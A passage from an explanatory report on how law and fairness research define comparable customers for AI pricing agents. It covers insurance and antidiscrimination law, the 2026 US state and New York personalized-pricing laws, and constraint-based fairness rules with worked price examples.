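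US insurance law compares people by both class and risk. Most states have laws modelled on an act drafted by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. For health and accident cover, these laws forbid unfair discrimination between people of the same class and essentially the same hazard, meaning the risk they bring to the insurer. For life insurance, the laws use equal life expectancy instead of hazard. If class were the only test, an insurer could justify any difference in treatment by inventing another class. Including hazard makes that harder, because two people with the same expected claims remain comparable even if one of them rarely shops around. From 2014, regulators in Maryland and several other states told home and car insurers not to charge people more for being unlikely to switch insurers.

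Legislators and courts can also rule out a reason that predicts cost. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics. Since December 2012, insurers must treat a man and a woman who are otherwise alike as comparable when setting premiums, even if one sex has more accidents.

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, a US law meant to protect small shops from the buying power of chains, compares buyers first by what they buy. It restricts charging buyers different prices for goods "of like grade and quality" where this may harm competition. In a 1966 case about the dairy company Borden, the Supreme Court held that evaporated milk sold under Borden's own brand and chemically identical milk sold under shops' labels were of like grade and quality, even though shoppers would pay more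 for the brand. A seller can defend a price gap by showing that the costs of making, selling or delivering the goods differed, or that it was meeting a competitor's price in good faith. The Act doesn't let a seller defend the gap on the grounds that a buyer bargained badly, but courts do excuse a seller if the buyer who paid more knew about the lower price and could realistically have had it.

That last principle would help to decide Ben's case. The discount was open to him if the provider told every customer that they could ask for it, but not really if only confident customers guessed that they could. The Act itself would not help Ben, because it covers goods, not services, and deals with harm to competition, so household customers can rarely use it. The Act matters more for an agent that sells stock to competing small shops.

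The UK's Equality Act 2010 protects people from discrimination because of characteristics such as race, sex and disability. It requires that there be "no material difference" between the circumstances of the people compared. A claimant can compare her treatment with how the firm treated a real person or how it would have treated a hypothetical one. Real people often turn out not to be comparable, as in a case that the House of Lords decided in 2003 under Northern Ireland's earlier sex discrimination law. Chief Inspector Shamoon had lost the job of appraising junior officers while two male colleagues kept it. The men did not count as comparators because officers had complained about how she did appraisals, and nobody had complained about how the men did theirs. One of the judges, Lord Nicholls, suggested it can be simpler to ask first why the employer treated the person as it did, which is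 also useful advice for anyone investigating an agent.

*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) applies EU law's two tests for discrimination to online prices. A firm discriminates directly when it treats someone less favourably than it treats, or would treat, another person in a comparable situation, on grounds such as ethnic origin. An agent that quoted Dev €48 because of his ethnicity would be discriminating directly. Indirect discrimination happens when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim.

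Direct discrimination involves a comparison between individuals and indirect discrimination a comparison between groups, so a firm can treat every pair of matched customers alike and still discriminate indirectly. As Zuiderveen Borgesius explains, the four main EU non-discrimination directives differ in scope. Those on race and on gender cover goods and services, but the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment, although member states can go further. None of them makes low income a protected characteristic. If the agent charged Dev more because of his age or his poverty, he would have to rely on national law or on other rules, such as consumer law.

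### Renewing customers in UK insurance

In UK home and motor insurance, the comparator for a renewing customer is an equivalent new customer. Since January 2022, an insurer may not charge the renewing customer more than it would charge the new one. Before that, insurers used to attract new customers with low prices and then raise the prices at each renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, found that about six million customers were paying high prices in 2018 and would have saved about £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk.

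"Equivalent" means that the new customer has the same risk and cover and uses the same sales channel. Someone who bought a policy online, for instance, compares her price with that of a new customer buying online. Insurers may still vary prices by risk, cover and channel, but they may no longer charge a customer more because she has stayed longer. An insurer could have tried to avoid the rule by closing a policy to new customers, so that existing customers had no one to compare themselves with. For these policies, the FCA therefore made insurers use a closely matched policy that is still on sale.

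Before the rule took effect, the FCA forecast that it would save customers £4.2 billion over ten years. It also expected new customers to lose some of their discounts, which higher renewal prices had helped pay for. The rule doesn't cap prices, so an insurer can comply by charging new and renewing customers alike more.

An insurer with a fixed pricing formula can find a renewing customer's equivalent new price by running the formula as if she were new. When an agent bargains, a new customer's price depends on how she haggles, so "the equivalent new price" could mean the agent's opening offer, the average of its final deals or the price that a determined haggler gets. A firm applying the principle to such an agent would have to choose one. The opening offer is the easiest to check, but if most new customers haggle and most renewing customers don't, equal opening offers would still leave renewing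 customers paying more.

### Permitted reasons in the 2026 state pricing laws

In 2026 Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey passed laws that restrict personalized pricing, with listed exceptions. Each exception is in effect a permitted reason to charge two shoppers different prices. The table draws on two accounts of the laws, Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

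| Reason for a different price | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of supplying the customer | Permitted | Permitted if justifiable | Permitted if reasonable and the price changes at most once in 24 hours |
| Local supply and demand | Permitted | Permitted if justifiable | Not listed |
| Loyalty programme the customer chose to join | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted on uniform terms |
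| Membership of a broad group, such as veterans | Not listed | Permitted on public terms | Permitted on public terms |
| Discount to keep an existing customer | Permitted | Permitted if posted prominently | Only on public and uniform terms |
| Customer agreed to give data in return for the price | Permitted | Not listed | Not listed |
| Correcting a wrong price | Permitted | Permitted | Not listed |

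The laws cover different sellers. Maryland's has applied to large food shops and food-delivery services since October 2026. New Jersey's starts in August 2027 and covers groceries, including household goods such as paper products and pet food. Connecticut's ban starts in July 2027 and applies to retailers of goods and to delivery services. That ban would not stop a broadband provider from personalizing its prices, although the provider might have to disclose that it had used personal data to raise a price. A similar California bill for retailers, AB 2564, passed the state Assembly but died on August 31, 2026.

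Cost is on all three lists, so if Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev were buying groceries and Chloe's delivery cost €4 more, the shop could charge her €4 more in every state. Willingness to pay is on none of them. Discounts for keeping customers can still reflect it, since a shop has most reason to offer them to people who would otherwise leave. Connecticut requires the shop to post these discounts and their terms prominently, so other customers can at least learn that they exist. New Jersey has no separate exception for them, so a shop there would have to make the conditions public and offer the discount to everyone who met them. Dev, who asked as Ana did, would then get what Ana got, and Ben would know that he could ask.

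Maryland's law forbids only higher prices, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, while the other two laws apply whether personal data raises or lowers the price. But a price is only higher relative to another price. In the broadband example, three people pay more than normal if the normal price is €42, but if it is €55, nobody does and three people get a discount. A shop could therefore raise its list price and use personal data to give discounts, so it matters who sets the normal price and whether anybody really pays it.

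All three laws concern differences that a firm makes using personal data. They would probably not forbid the €6 difference between Ana and Dev if it arose only because a language model happened to answer them differently, and not from anything in their data. An unexplained difference can therefore be lawful, so a firm that wants to treat comparable customers alike has to do more than comply with these laws.

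### New York's bill and negotiated prices

New York's One Fair Price Act would go further because it covers goods and services generally. The legislature passed it on June 4, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by November 13, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports that she has until December 31 to act. She may sign it on condition that the legislature amends it in 2027, which could change the details below.

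The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would define surveillance pricing as pricing by an algorithm that uses personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. It would exempt "bona fide custom discounts", such as those for members of a loyalty programme, for seniors or teachers who identify themselves, and for customers with a particular purchase history. The firm would have to offer such a discount uniformly to everyone who meets the disclosed conditions. Under that rule, the shopper who got money off a fifth bar stool for mentioning her first four could keep her discount only if every other owner of four stools could have it too. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* adds that a firm that applies a discount automatically must tell the customer that she qualifies.

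The bill doesn't mention negotiation, and its definitions are inconsistent about whether negotiated prices are covered. Its main ban applies to the "reference price", which is a price openly offered to the public for a reasonable time, and the "consumer price", which is the reference price after generally available discounts. A price agreed with one person in a private chat seems to be neither, so a firm could argue that the ban doesn't cover it.

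But the bill also bans publishing an "offer" that uses surveillance pricing, and collecting or using personal data to make such pricing possible. Its definition of an algorithm is broad enough to include a language model. Personal data means anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device, which may include a message in which a logged-in customer types that she can pay €45. If so, an agent that responds by offering her a different price from someone else's is using her data to set it, and a discount agreed that way fits none of the exemptions. The question would remain open until the attorney general issued rules or a court decided a case, so a firm that lets its agent haggle with New Yorkers would be taking a risk if it assumed that the bill didn't cover negotiated prices.

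The bill protects only people who buy for personal, family or household use, so a small supplier bargaining with Walmart's chatbot could not rely on it. It also exempts firms subject to insurance law and credit terms based on an assessment of creditworthiness.

The Business Council of New York State (2026) objected that an earlier version of the bill would ban ordinary discounts, such as an extra 10% for a shopper who had left a coat in her online cart. The version that passed lets a shop use marketing to win a customer back, but the discount it advertises to her must be generally available without the use of personal data. An extra 10% for her alone still seems to be forbidden. Connecticut would allow an offer to re-engage a lapsed customer if the shop posted the terms. Two shoppers who differ only in that one abandoned a cart would then be comparable in New York but not necessarily in Connecticut.

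New York City's council also voted 44 to 5 on November 12 for a ban, with exceptions for transparent discounts such as those for veterans and students. Seattle enacted a similar ban in October. Smalley reports that the New York council cited a whistleblower from a large rideshare company, who said its app charged people more for the same ride when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. A low battery doesn't add to the cost of providing the ride, so it would be a strange reason to treat two passengers as not comparable.

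### Classes so narrow that nobody is comparable

A comparator class can be too small to use even if each condition that defines it looks sensible. Suppose a firm sorts 100,000 customers by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether someone has a contract or has called customer service. Ten conditions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible classes, with about 98 customers in each if they are evenly spread. Twenty conditions make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 classes, about ten times the number of customers, so roughly nine in ten customers would be alone in their class. Real customers cluster, so fewer would be alone, but a few dozen conditions would still isolate most of them.

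This is a particular danger with an agent that chats, because no two customers write exactly the same messages. If "bargained in the same way" means "used the same words", even Ana and Dev are no longer comparable, and the provider can explain the €6 by pointing to any small difference in wording. So the firm has to describe conduct in broad terms, such as "asked for a discount" or "named a competitor's price".

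The law also allows a comparison with how a firm would have treated somebody else. A court has to guess what a human salesperson would have done, but an investigator can give an AI agent the same conversation again with one detail changed, provided the model and its instructions are still available. Researchers have also proposed replacing sharp classes with a rule that prices may differ only in proportion to how different two customers are, but somebody still has to decide which differences count.

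### Conditions that stand in for a protected characteristic

A condition can also divide customers by race or sex without mentioning either. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how the Princeton Review, a US tutoring company, varied its prices by neighbourhood, with higher prices in areas where many people of Asian descent lived. The company presumably did not intend this and may simply have charged more where people kept buying at higher prices.

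Treating people as comparable only if they live in the same neighbourhood hides price gaps between groups that come from pricing by neighbourhood. Suppose two areas have 100 customers each. In the first, 80 customers belong to a minority and everybody pays $50. In the second, 20 belong to the minority and everybody pays $40. Members of the minority pay $48 on average and everyone else pays $42, but comparing neighbours doesn't show this $6 gap because everyone in an area pays the same price.

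Whether the firm can justify that $6 depends on what the neighbourhood indicates. Location can indicate delivery cost, which is a reason on all three states' lists. It can also indicate how few alternatives someone has. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites 2012 research which found that one online store charged people in the American countryside more than people in large cities, who could easily go to a competitor's shop. The people charged more were also poorer on average. Smalley mentions a San Francisco news outlet's test in which New York hotel rooms were cheaper on a browser set to Phoenix or the Midwest than on one set to San Francisco, although a room costs the hotel about the same wherever the guest lives.

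A firm can reduce the problem by using the cost itself instead of the location. If delivery to one address costs €4 more, the agent needs only that figure, not the postcode. Maryland's law instead restricts covered shops' use of data that identifies a protected characteristic "directly or by implication" if that use denies a customer an advantage that others get. That wording could cover a postcode, but a firm may struggle to tell which of its data imply a protected characteristic unless it compares groups as well as individuals.

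### Conditions shaped by earlier unfair treatment

Suppose the broadband provider tells its agent to raise every price by 5% at renewal. Ana's price goes from €42 to €44.10 and Dev's from €48 to €50.40, so the gap between them grows from €6 to €6.30 even though the agent applied the same rule to both. If the provider adds "same price last year" to the criteria for the comparator class, Ana and Dev are no longer comparable, and the provider can explain the €6.30 gap by pointing to the earlier €6 gap, which nobody could explain.

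Purchase history can have the same effect. A customer who once got worse prices may have bought less, and so ends up in a lower loyalty tier with smaller discounts. New York's bill would permit discounts based on purchase history and require firms to offer them uniformly, but that does not help a customer whose history was shaped by the firm's earlier unfair treatment. Similarly, many US states restrict employers from asking applicants what they earned in their last job, so that one low salary does not determine the next. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that negotiates pay for an employer.

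The unfairness may also come from somebody other than the decision-maker. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the US Supreme Court developed the idea of indirect discrimination, a power company required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. Black applicants in North Carolina had gone to inferior segregated schools and were much less likely to meet those requirements. The company had not shown that either requirement measured the ability to do the work. It should have treated people as comparable if they could do the job equally well, whether or not they had the diploma or test scores.

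Banning every condition that results from past unfairness would go too far. A borrower's debts may come partly from years of unfairly low pay, but they still affect whether she can repay a new loan, and lending her too much could harm her. A firm has a better case for using such a condition if it predicts a real cost and did not result from the firm's own actions. Last year's broadband price fails on both points, because Dev costs the provider no more to serve than Ana does and the provider's own agent set the price.

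### Whom customers compare themselves with

Customers rarely know a firm's list of permitted reasons. They compare themselves with people they happen to know. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, build this into a model of a shop that sells one product at a different price to each member of a social network. Each customer compares her price with the average that her friends pay. For customer i, the difference is

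Δᵢ = pᵢ − (average price of i's friends)

A customer with no friends in the network makes no comparison, so her difference is zero. The model then turns each difference into a feeling of unfairness, η, between −1 and 1:

ηᵢ = tanh(βΔᵢ) if she pays more than her friends

ηᵢ = tanh(αΔᵢ) if she pays the same or less

The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off. Because β is larger than α, paying €5 too much upsets a customer more than paying €5 less pleases her. The model multiplies her chance of buying by (1 − ηᵢ), so she is less likely to buy if she feels resentful and more likely to buy if she feels she got a bargain.

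Dev's chance of buying the broadband plan can depend heavily on which other customers he knows. Chen and colleagues set the sensitivities α and β to 0.1 and 0.2 in one of their simulations. With those values, if Dev's only friend on the plan is Ana, his price is €6 higher than hers, so η is tanh(1.2), or about 0.83, and his chance of buying falls by 83%. If his only friend is Ben, his price is €7 lower than Ben's, so η is about −0.60 and his chance of buying rises by 60%. The provider offers Dev the same price and treats him the same way in both cases. The sensitivities were chosen for a simulation with its own price scale, so the exact percentages mean little for real broadband.

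To test the model, Chen and colleagues used friendships and profiles from Pokec, a Slovak social network, and simulated what each member would pay. They trained a pricing system that accounted for these friendships while keeping the average prices for men and women within 0.5 of each other. In one simulated market, the best version earned an average of 11.94 per customer, compared with 5.90 when everyone was charged the same price. A version that ignored friendships earned 10.21, so most of the gain came from charging people different prices.

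In another version, the average customer paid 45.64 less than her friends did. This can happen when popular customers pay more. Suppose Eva pays €60 and has four friends who each pay €40 and know only her. Each of the four sees a saving of €20, while Eva pays €20 more than her friends. The average difference across all five is (4 × −20 + 20) / 5 = −€12, so the typical customer feels lucky. Charging all five €44 would bring in the same revenue, but nobody would feel lucky.

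A firm could use this to make its prices look fair when they aren't, by charging more to the few people with whom many others compare themselves. A stricter rule would require any two friends' prices to be close. Suppose friends' prices may differ by at most €2. If Ana is friends with Dev and Dev is friends with Ben, then Ana's and Ben's prices can differ by at most €4, even if the two have never met. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in most networks this rule forces nearly everyone's price to be the same, which protects customers but leaves little room for prices to reflect even differences in cost.

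The model simulates a pricing algorithm's customers, who always know what their friends pay. People who haggle with an agent in private may never learn what their friends paid, and if they do, they may also hear how a friend got a lower price. Still, the model suggests that complaints are a poor guide to where an agent treats people unfairly. If Chloe knows Ana, she may feel cheated over €4 that only covers her own extra cost. If Dev knows only Ben, he will think he got a bargain and never learn about the €6 that nobody can explain.

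## Fairness rules as constraints on prices, and what they cost

A firm that wants its agent to treat comparable customers alike can write this requirement into the agent's mandate as a constraint that prices must meet. The pricing system then looks for the most profitable prices that meet it. Writing the rule as a formula makes the firm define exactly what it means by fair, and lets it work out beforehand what the rule will cost and who will pay for it.

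Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand get similar outcomes. Group fairness requires that the distribution of outcomes be similar across groups, such as men and women. Most research on both concerns a seller without competitors that offers each customer a single take-it-or-leave-it price. An agent that haggles doesn't set the final price alone, so a firm would have to apply these requirements either to the final prices or to the lowest price it lets the agent accept from each customer.

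### Similar people, similar prices

The best-known formula for individual fairness comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues, who proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Applied to prices, it requires that for any two customers i and j

|pᵢ − pⱼ| ≤ L × d(i, j)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two prices, and d(i, j) is the distance between the customers, a number that is small when they are alike in the ways that matter. The constant L converts distance into money. If the distance is the difference in cost to serve and L is 1, two customers whose costs differ by €4 may pay prices up to €4 apart, and two who cost the same must pay the same price.

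A rule of this kind prevents prices from jumping at a cutoff. A shop that groups customers by whether they spent more than €1,000 last year can charge quite different prices to someone who spent €999 and someone who spent €1,001. Under the formula, their prices have to be almost equal.

*Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets* (Das, Dhamal and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a firm that sorts its customers into segments by their features, such as the kind of computer they use, and sets one price per segment. Prices are α-fair if |pᵢ − pⱼ| ≤ α × d(i, j) for every pair of segments. Here α plays the same role as L. When α is zero, the firm must charge everyone the same price, and as α rises, the firm can vary its prices more.

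Dwork and her colleagues allowed for systems that may decide partly at random, and required that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. An agent that quotes every customer either €480 or €520 on a coin toss passes that test, because everyone has the same chance of each price. It fails the version written for prices, since two identical customers can end up €40 apart, and the one who pays more is unlikely to be satisfied that both had the same chance. A language model's answers vary, so a firm that uses one to set prices has to decide which version to apply.

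The formula also limits price differences without ever requiring them, so a firm that charges everybody the same price complies even if one customer costs far more to serve than another. Anyone who thinks different cases deserve different treatment would have to add a separate condition, such as a minimum price gap.

### Who supplies the distance

The mathematics does not determine how different two people are. Das and colleagues assume that a measure of this distance exists. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose one or a civil rights organization could propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision.

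Most of the moral judgment lies in how distance is defined. Suppose four people want the same download, which costs the firm nothing to supply, and would pay at most €10, €8, €6 and €4 for it. If distance means the difference in cost to serve, every distance is zero and all four must pay the same price. If distance means the difference in willingness to pay and L is 1, the firm may charge them €10, €8, €6 and €4, the most each would pay. In both cases the firm can truthfully report that it satisfies individual fairness. People who disagree about whether willingness to pay is a good reason for a higher price will therefore disagree about how to define the distance d.

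A realistic measure would combine several features, so their weights would matter too. Suppose a firm defines distance as the difference in cost plus 0.1 times the difference in years as a customer, and sets L at 1. Each extra year can then justify a price difference of up to ten cents. Someone has to defend that figure on non-technical grounds. A firm could avoid doing so by fitting the weights to its own past prices, but the measure would then treat the firm's past price differences as justified.

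The firm also earns more when the distances are larger, so it has a conflict of interest in choosing them. Telling the agent to judge who is similar doesn't remove the conflict, because the agent works for the firm. It would be better if someone outside the sales department set the measure before the agent quotes its first price, and better still if customers or a regulator could see it.

### Rules that compare groups

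A group rule needs no distance measure, though somebody must choose the groups. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, set out several such rules. The simplest is equal average prices:

E[P | A] = E[P | B]

E[P | A] is the average price the firm quotes to members of group A. A stricter rule than equal averages requires the whole distribution of prices to match, so that the firm quotes each price to the same share of both groups. The firm could also aim for equal access, where the same share of each group buys, though this makes more sense for vaccines or broadband than for mattresses.

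An agent that can't see which group customers belong to can still charge the groups different prices on average, for example by setting prices by neighbourhood. To equalize the averages, the firm has to know or estimate each customer's group. Kallus and Zhou find that a firm earns less when it has to meet the rule without using group membership than when it may use it. In one simple case, where both groups respond to prices in the same way, some customers in both groups also pay more. An agent that has no information about its customers' race can't check whether its average prices differ by race, so the firm has to check separately.

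Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, bring in cost to serve. Their rule is that for every cost c and every set of prices M

P(p ∈ M | c, A) = P(p ∈ M | c, B)

In words, people who cost the same to serve must face the same distribution of prices, whichever group they belong to. If 30% of the men who cost €30 a month to serve get a quote of €40, so must 30% of the women who cost €30 a month to serve. The firm may charge one group more because its members cost more to serve, but not because they have fewer alternatives.

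Strack and Yang's main example is lending. US law requires lenders to offer the same interest rates to Black and white borrowers with the same expected cost of default. The federal consumer finance regulator investigated Wells Fargo over how often it gave women and Black applicants pricing exceptions, which took 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points off the rate implied by an applicant's credit risk. These exceptions resemble the concessions that a haggling agent makes, so a firm could also check how often its agent makes concessions to each group.

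If the price depends on which group a customer claims to belong to, some customers will lie. Liu and Sun (2025), in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, let the seller choose a limit δ on the price gap between two customers who differ only in their group. Customers have no reason to lie if saving δ isn't worth the trouble of pretending, for example by forging a student card. Typing "I'm a student" into a chat takes almost no effort, so an agent that takes customers at their word will give the student price to anyone who asks for it.

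### Four buyers under five pricing rules

The download example shows how much these rules differ. Group A contains the people who would pay €10 and €6, and group B contains those who would pay €8 and €4. The firm knows the most each person would pay, and they buy if the price is no higher than that. The table gives a most profitable set of prices under each rule.

| Rule | A, would pay €10 | A, would pay €6 | B, would pay €8 | B, would pay €4 | Firm earns | Buyers keep |
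|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10 | €6 | €8 | €4 | €28 | €0 |
| One price for everybody | €6 | €6 | €6 | Quoted €6, doesn't buy | €18 | €6 |
| Prices at most €3 apart | €7 | €6 | €7 | €4 | €24 | €4 |
| Equal average prices | €10 | €6 | €8 | Quoted €8, doesn't buy | €24 | €0 |
| Same price distribution in both groups | €8 | €4 | €8 | €4 | €24 | €4 |

The last column shows consumer surplus, the total difference between the most each buyer would have paid and what they did pay. If the firm charges everyone the same price, it earns the most at €6, where three people buy and it takes in €18. It would earn €16 at €4, with four buyers, or at €8, with two. At €10 it would sell only one copy.

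To find the best prices in the last row, Strack and Yang's method pairs each member of group A with a member of group B and charges both the same, so the two groups face the same prices. If the firm pairs the €10 buyer with the €8 buyer, it should charge them €8 each and earn €16, since a price of €10 would lose one of them. It charges the other pair €4 each and earns €8, for a total of €24. The opposite pairing earns only €22. The firm would charge the €10 and €4 buyers €10 each and sell one copy, then charge the other two €6 each and earn €12.

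Treating the groups equally still leaves the two members of group A paying €8 and €4, though they cost the same to serve. A customer who thinks only cost should matter has as strong a complaint as she would with no rule. Limiting all prices to a €3 range keeps individual prices closer together, but group A then pays €6.50 on average and group B pays €5.50. The firm earns €24 under either rule, so it has no financial reason to prefer one.

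Requiring equal average prices is the weakest protection. The firm quotes €8 to someone in group B who would pay at most €4. It knows he will leave, but his quote raises group B's average to €8, the same as group A's. The firm could also have met the rule by selling to all four people for the same total of €24, but if each copy cost even a cent to supply, it would make more profit by selling three. Counting only the prices people paid would not help, because the one remaining buyer in group B also pays €8.

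Requiring both groups to face the same distribution of prices can also leave some people unable to buy. Suppose the person in group A who would pay the most is willing to pay €14 instead of €10. The firm then earns more by pairing her with the person in group B who would pay only €4. It quotes them both €14, sells only to her, and charges the other two people €6 each. This earns €26, compared with €24 from prices of €8 and €4. The firm has complied because each group was quoted one price of €14 and one of €6, but it quoted €14 to the person in group B only to satisfy the rule.

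Strack and Yang show that the firm's best prices follow this pattern in much larger markets too. The people who value the product most pay its full value to them, those in the middle pay less than it is worth to them, and those who value it least are offered prices they will refuse.

A stricter version of the rule covers outcomes as well as offers, so that equal shares of each group buy at each price. In the example with the €14 buyer, the firm then has to go back to €8 and €4, and everybody buys. Group A now keeps €8 in total, up from nothing. Group B keeps nothing, because its €8 buyer loses the €2 he used to save and its other member pays the full €4 the download is worth to him. Strack and Yang prove that, by this measure, the stricter rule generally hurts the group with the lower values. If that group is the poorer one, the rule may hurt the people it was supposed to protect. However,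 the measure gives no weight to the fact that another member of group B can now buy, which could be the most important change for a loan or a vaccine. The group with lower values also need not be the disadvantaged one, since people may be willing to pay more because they have no alternative.

### Why a firm has to choose one rule

Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei prove in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* that a firm usually cannot achieve all of these kinds of equality together. They consider a firm that sets one price for each of two groups and might equalize four things: the price, the share of people who buy, the average surplus, and the average value that non-buyers place on the product, which is meant to capture how much they lose by going without it. No prices can equalize all four unless both groups value the product equally on average.

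Even two fairness rules can conflict. Suppose the most that people in one group would pay is spread evenly between zero and €10, and in the other between zero and €20. If everyone faces a price of €5, half of the first group buys and three-quarters of the second. To sell to half of each group, the firm has to charge the second group €10. If a regulator required both equal prices and equal access, no pricing system could comply unless the product were free or so expensive that nobody bought it.

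Cohen and colleagues also study partial versions of each rule. If G is the gap between the groups when the firm is free to do as it likes, a partial rule requires

gap ≤ (1 − t) × G

where t runs from 0, which is no rule, to 1, which is full equality. For two common kinds of demand, they find that closing a little of the price gap makes society as a whole better off, counting both profit and consumer surplus. Closing a little of the gap in purchases or in average surplus makes it worse off.

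Closing too much of the price gap can backfire. In one of their examples, with the amounts multiplied by ten, a product costs €6 to supply. The most anyone would pay is €10 in a group making up 35% of customers, and €45 in the group making up the rest. Without a rule, the firm would charge the first group €8 and the second €25.50. If a rule requires slightly closer prices, the firm complies and buyers gain overall. But if the rule closes more than about a fifth of the gap, the firm charges everyone €25.50, which nobody in the first group will pay. The firm loses little, because that group provided only about 2.5% of its profit. The first group then goes without the product, and the second pays the same as before the rule.

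### What the rules cost the firm

Das and colleagues measure the cost of a fairness rule by dividing the revenue a firm could earn without it by the revenue it can earn with it. They show that this ratio has no upper limit in general. Suppose, for example, that 512 people would pay €1, 256 would pay €2, 128 would pay €4, and so on up to one person who would pay €512. A firm that charges each of these ten segments its own price earns €512 from each, or €5,120 in total. If a fairness rule requires a single price, the firm can earn at most €1,023, about a fifth as much. Adding more segments in the same pattern would increase the ratio.

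Most markets are less extreme. Das and colleagues show that a firm can always set α-fair prices and keep more than half of its revenue if revenue is a concave function of price, meaning that each extra euro in price adds less revenue than the one before.

Requiring equal price distributions across groups costs a firm even less if it knows its customers well. Strack and Yang prove that such a firm always keeps more than half of the total gain from trade, which is the difference between what the product is worth to customers and what it costs to supply. In an example with two groups of equal size and no supply costs, the firm keeps at least 95%, while the best single price would bring it less than 40%. Because the firm keeps most of the gain, buyers should not expect a rule against group discrimination to make personalized prices cheap. Members of a small group do better than members of a large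 one, because the firm fits its prices to the group that brings in more money.

A firm or regulator that wants to avoid both distances and groups can limit the range of prices. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, study two ways of doing so:

highest price − lowest price ≤ ε

(highest price − c) ≤ γ × (lowest price − c)

The first rule caps the difference between prices in euros, like the €3 limit in the table. The second caps the ratio between mark-ups over the cost c, so with γ = 2 nobody pays more than twice anyone else's mark-up. For many common patterns of demand, tightening either cap moves money from the firm to its buyers. It also reduces their combined gains, because the firm raises its lowest price and the people who can't pay that much stop buying. For the same profit, a cap on the difference leaves buyers better off than a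 cap on the ratio. A ratio is easier to apply across a catalogue, since a €5 limit would be very strict for sofas and meaningless for coffee. The model gives every customer the same cost, so a firm whose costs vary between customers would have to apply either cap to mark-ups.

### What happened when a firm tried it

These models assume that the firm knows what people would pay. The best evidence on what a firm can do with ordinary data comes from *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022), which reports two experiments with the recruitment website ZipRecruiter. The study focused on the site's smaller customers, businesses that wanted to advertise jobs and typically had fewer than 50 employees. They had to answer questions about themselves and the job before they saw a price.

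In the autumn of 2015, ZipRecruiter, which normally charged $99 a month, quoted each of 7,867 new customers one of ten monthly prices at random, from $19 to $399. Dubé and Misra used the results to estimate how customers who gave different answers to the sign-up questions would respond to different prices, and then worked out the most profitable prices for the firm.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected revenue per potential customer | Total consumer surplus compared with best single price |
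|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | 25% lower |
| Personalized, at most $499 | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | 2% lower |

Personalized prices would raise the seller's profit by 19% over the best single price, $327, and by 86% over the original price of $99. Buyers as a whole would lose more than the seller gained. Yet 63% of them would get a quote below $327, and these tended to be smaller firms that offered their staff fewer benefits. The losses would fall on a minority who would pay much more.

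ZipRecruiter's managers wanted the $499 cap partly because they feared that higher prices would annoy people. The cap removed nearly all of the loss to buyers and still left the firm with about 8% more than the best single price would have. A ceiling has an advantage over a limit on the range of prices, because the firm can't comply by raising its lowest price. Dubé and Misra don't expect the same figures to hold elsewhere, but a ceiling in an agent's mandate is easy enough to try.

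The surplus figures come from a demand model, but the second experiment tested the model's revenue predictions. ZipRecruiter quoted some new customers $99, others $249, and others a personalized price of no more than $499. It earned $22.57 per potential customer at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalized prices, close to what the model had predicted. The advantage of personalized prices over $249 fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. About 15% of customers bought whether the price was $249 or personalized, so personalized pricing did not visibly widen access.

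The comparison with $327 also makes personalized pricing look better for customers than it was. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, and none of the personalized prices in the table was that low. Customers quoted $200 benefited only relative to $327, a price the firm had never charged. After the first experiment, the firm settled on $249. Compared with that price, personalized prices with the cap reduced consumer surplus by 11%.

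Restricting the data the firm may use is not a reliable remedy. Dubé and Misra tested bans on various types of customer data and found that some of them left buyers worse off than full personalization did. A firm with less data makes coarser guesses, and whether these help or hurt buyers depends on which buyers the firm groups together.

A study of ride-hailing found a similar difference between the average effect and the effect on most riders. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, setting fares by riders' sensitivity to price and waiting time would raise the platform's profit by about 8% and lower total consumer surplus by 2% to 3%, compared with uniform pricing. Yet 62.5% of riders would be better off, and the losses would fall on those most willing to pay for a shorter wait.

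Kallus and Zhou study how pricing affects who gets a product. They used a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at a randomly chosen price. They estimate that 24.2% of people on low incomes would buy it at the single price that earns the most revenue. With personalized prices, that share rises to 27.5%, and revenue also rises slightly. They report a similar pattern for small loans, where more women and more people on low incomes would borrow at personalized interest rates than at the best single rate, and fewer better-off people would. The vaccine figures are based on what people said they would do, and even with personalized prices, most people on low incomes would remain unvaccinated. A free vaccine would presumably reach more of them, but someone would have to fund it.

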